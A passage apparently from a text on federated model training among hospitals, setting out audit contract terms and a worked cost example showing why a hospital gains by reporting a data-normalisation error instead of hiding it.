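   only the cost of repeating the affected rounds.
5. If a hospital cannot produce a file or explain its absence, the auditor
   may treat the related entry as false.
```

Under the first term, B immediately loses its influence on the model for any round in which it leaves an entry blank. The last term stops B from escaping responsibility by deleting the evidence, but still lets it explain that records are missing because of a disk failure or a patient's request for erasure.

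The fourth term matters most if the fault was an accident. Suppose B's technician discovers after round 15 that normalisation is off, and repeating a round costs €500. Reporting the error costs B €2,000 for the four affected rounds, whereas hiding it risks the full €200,000 and lets the damage grow with every further round.
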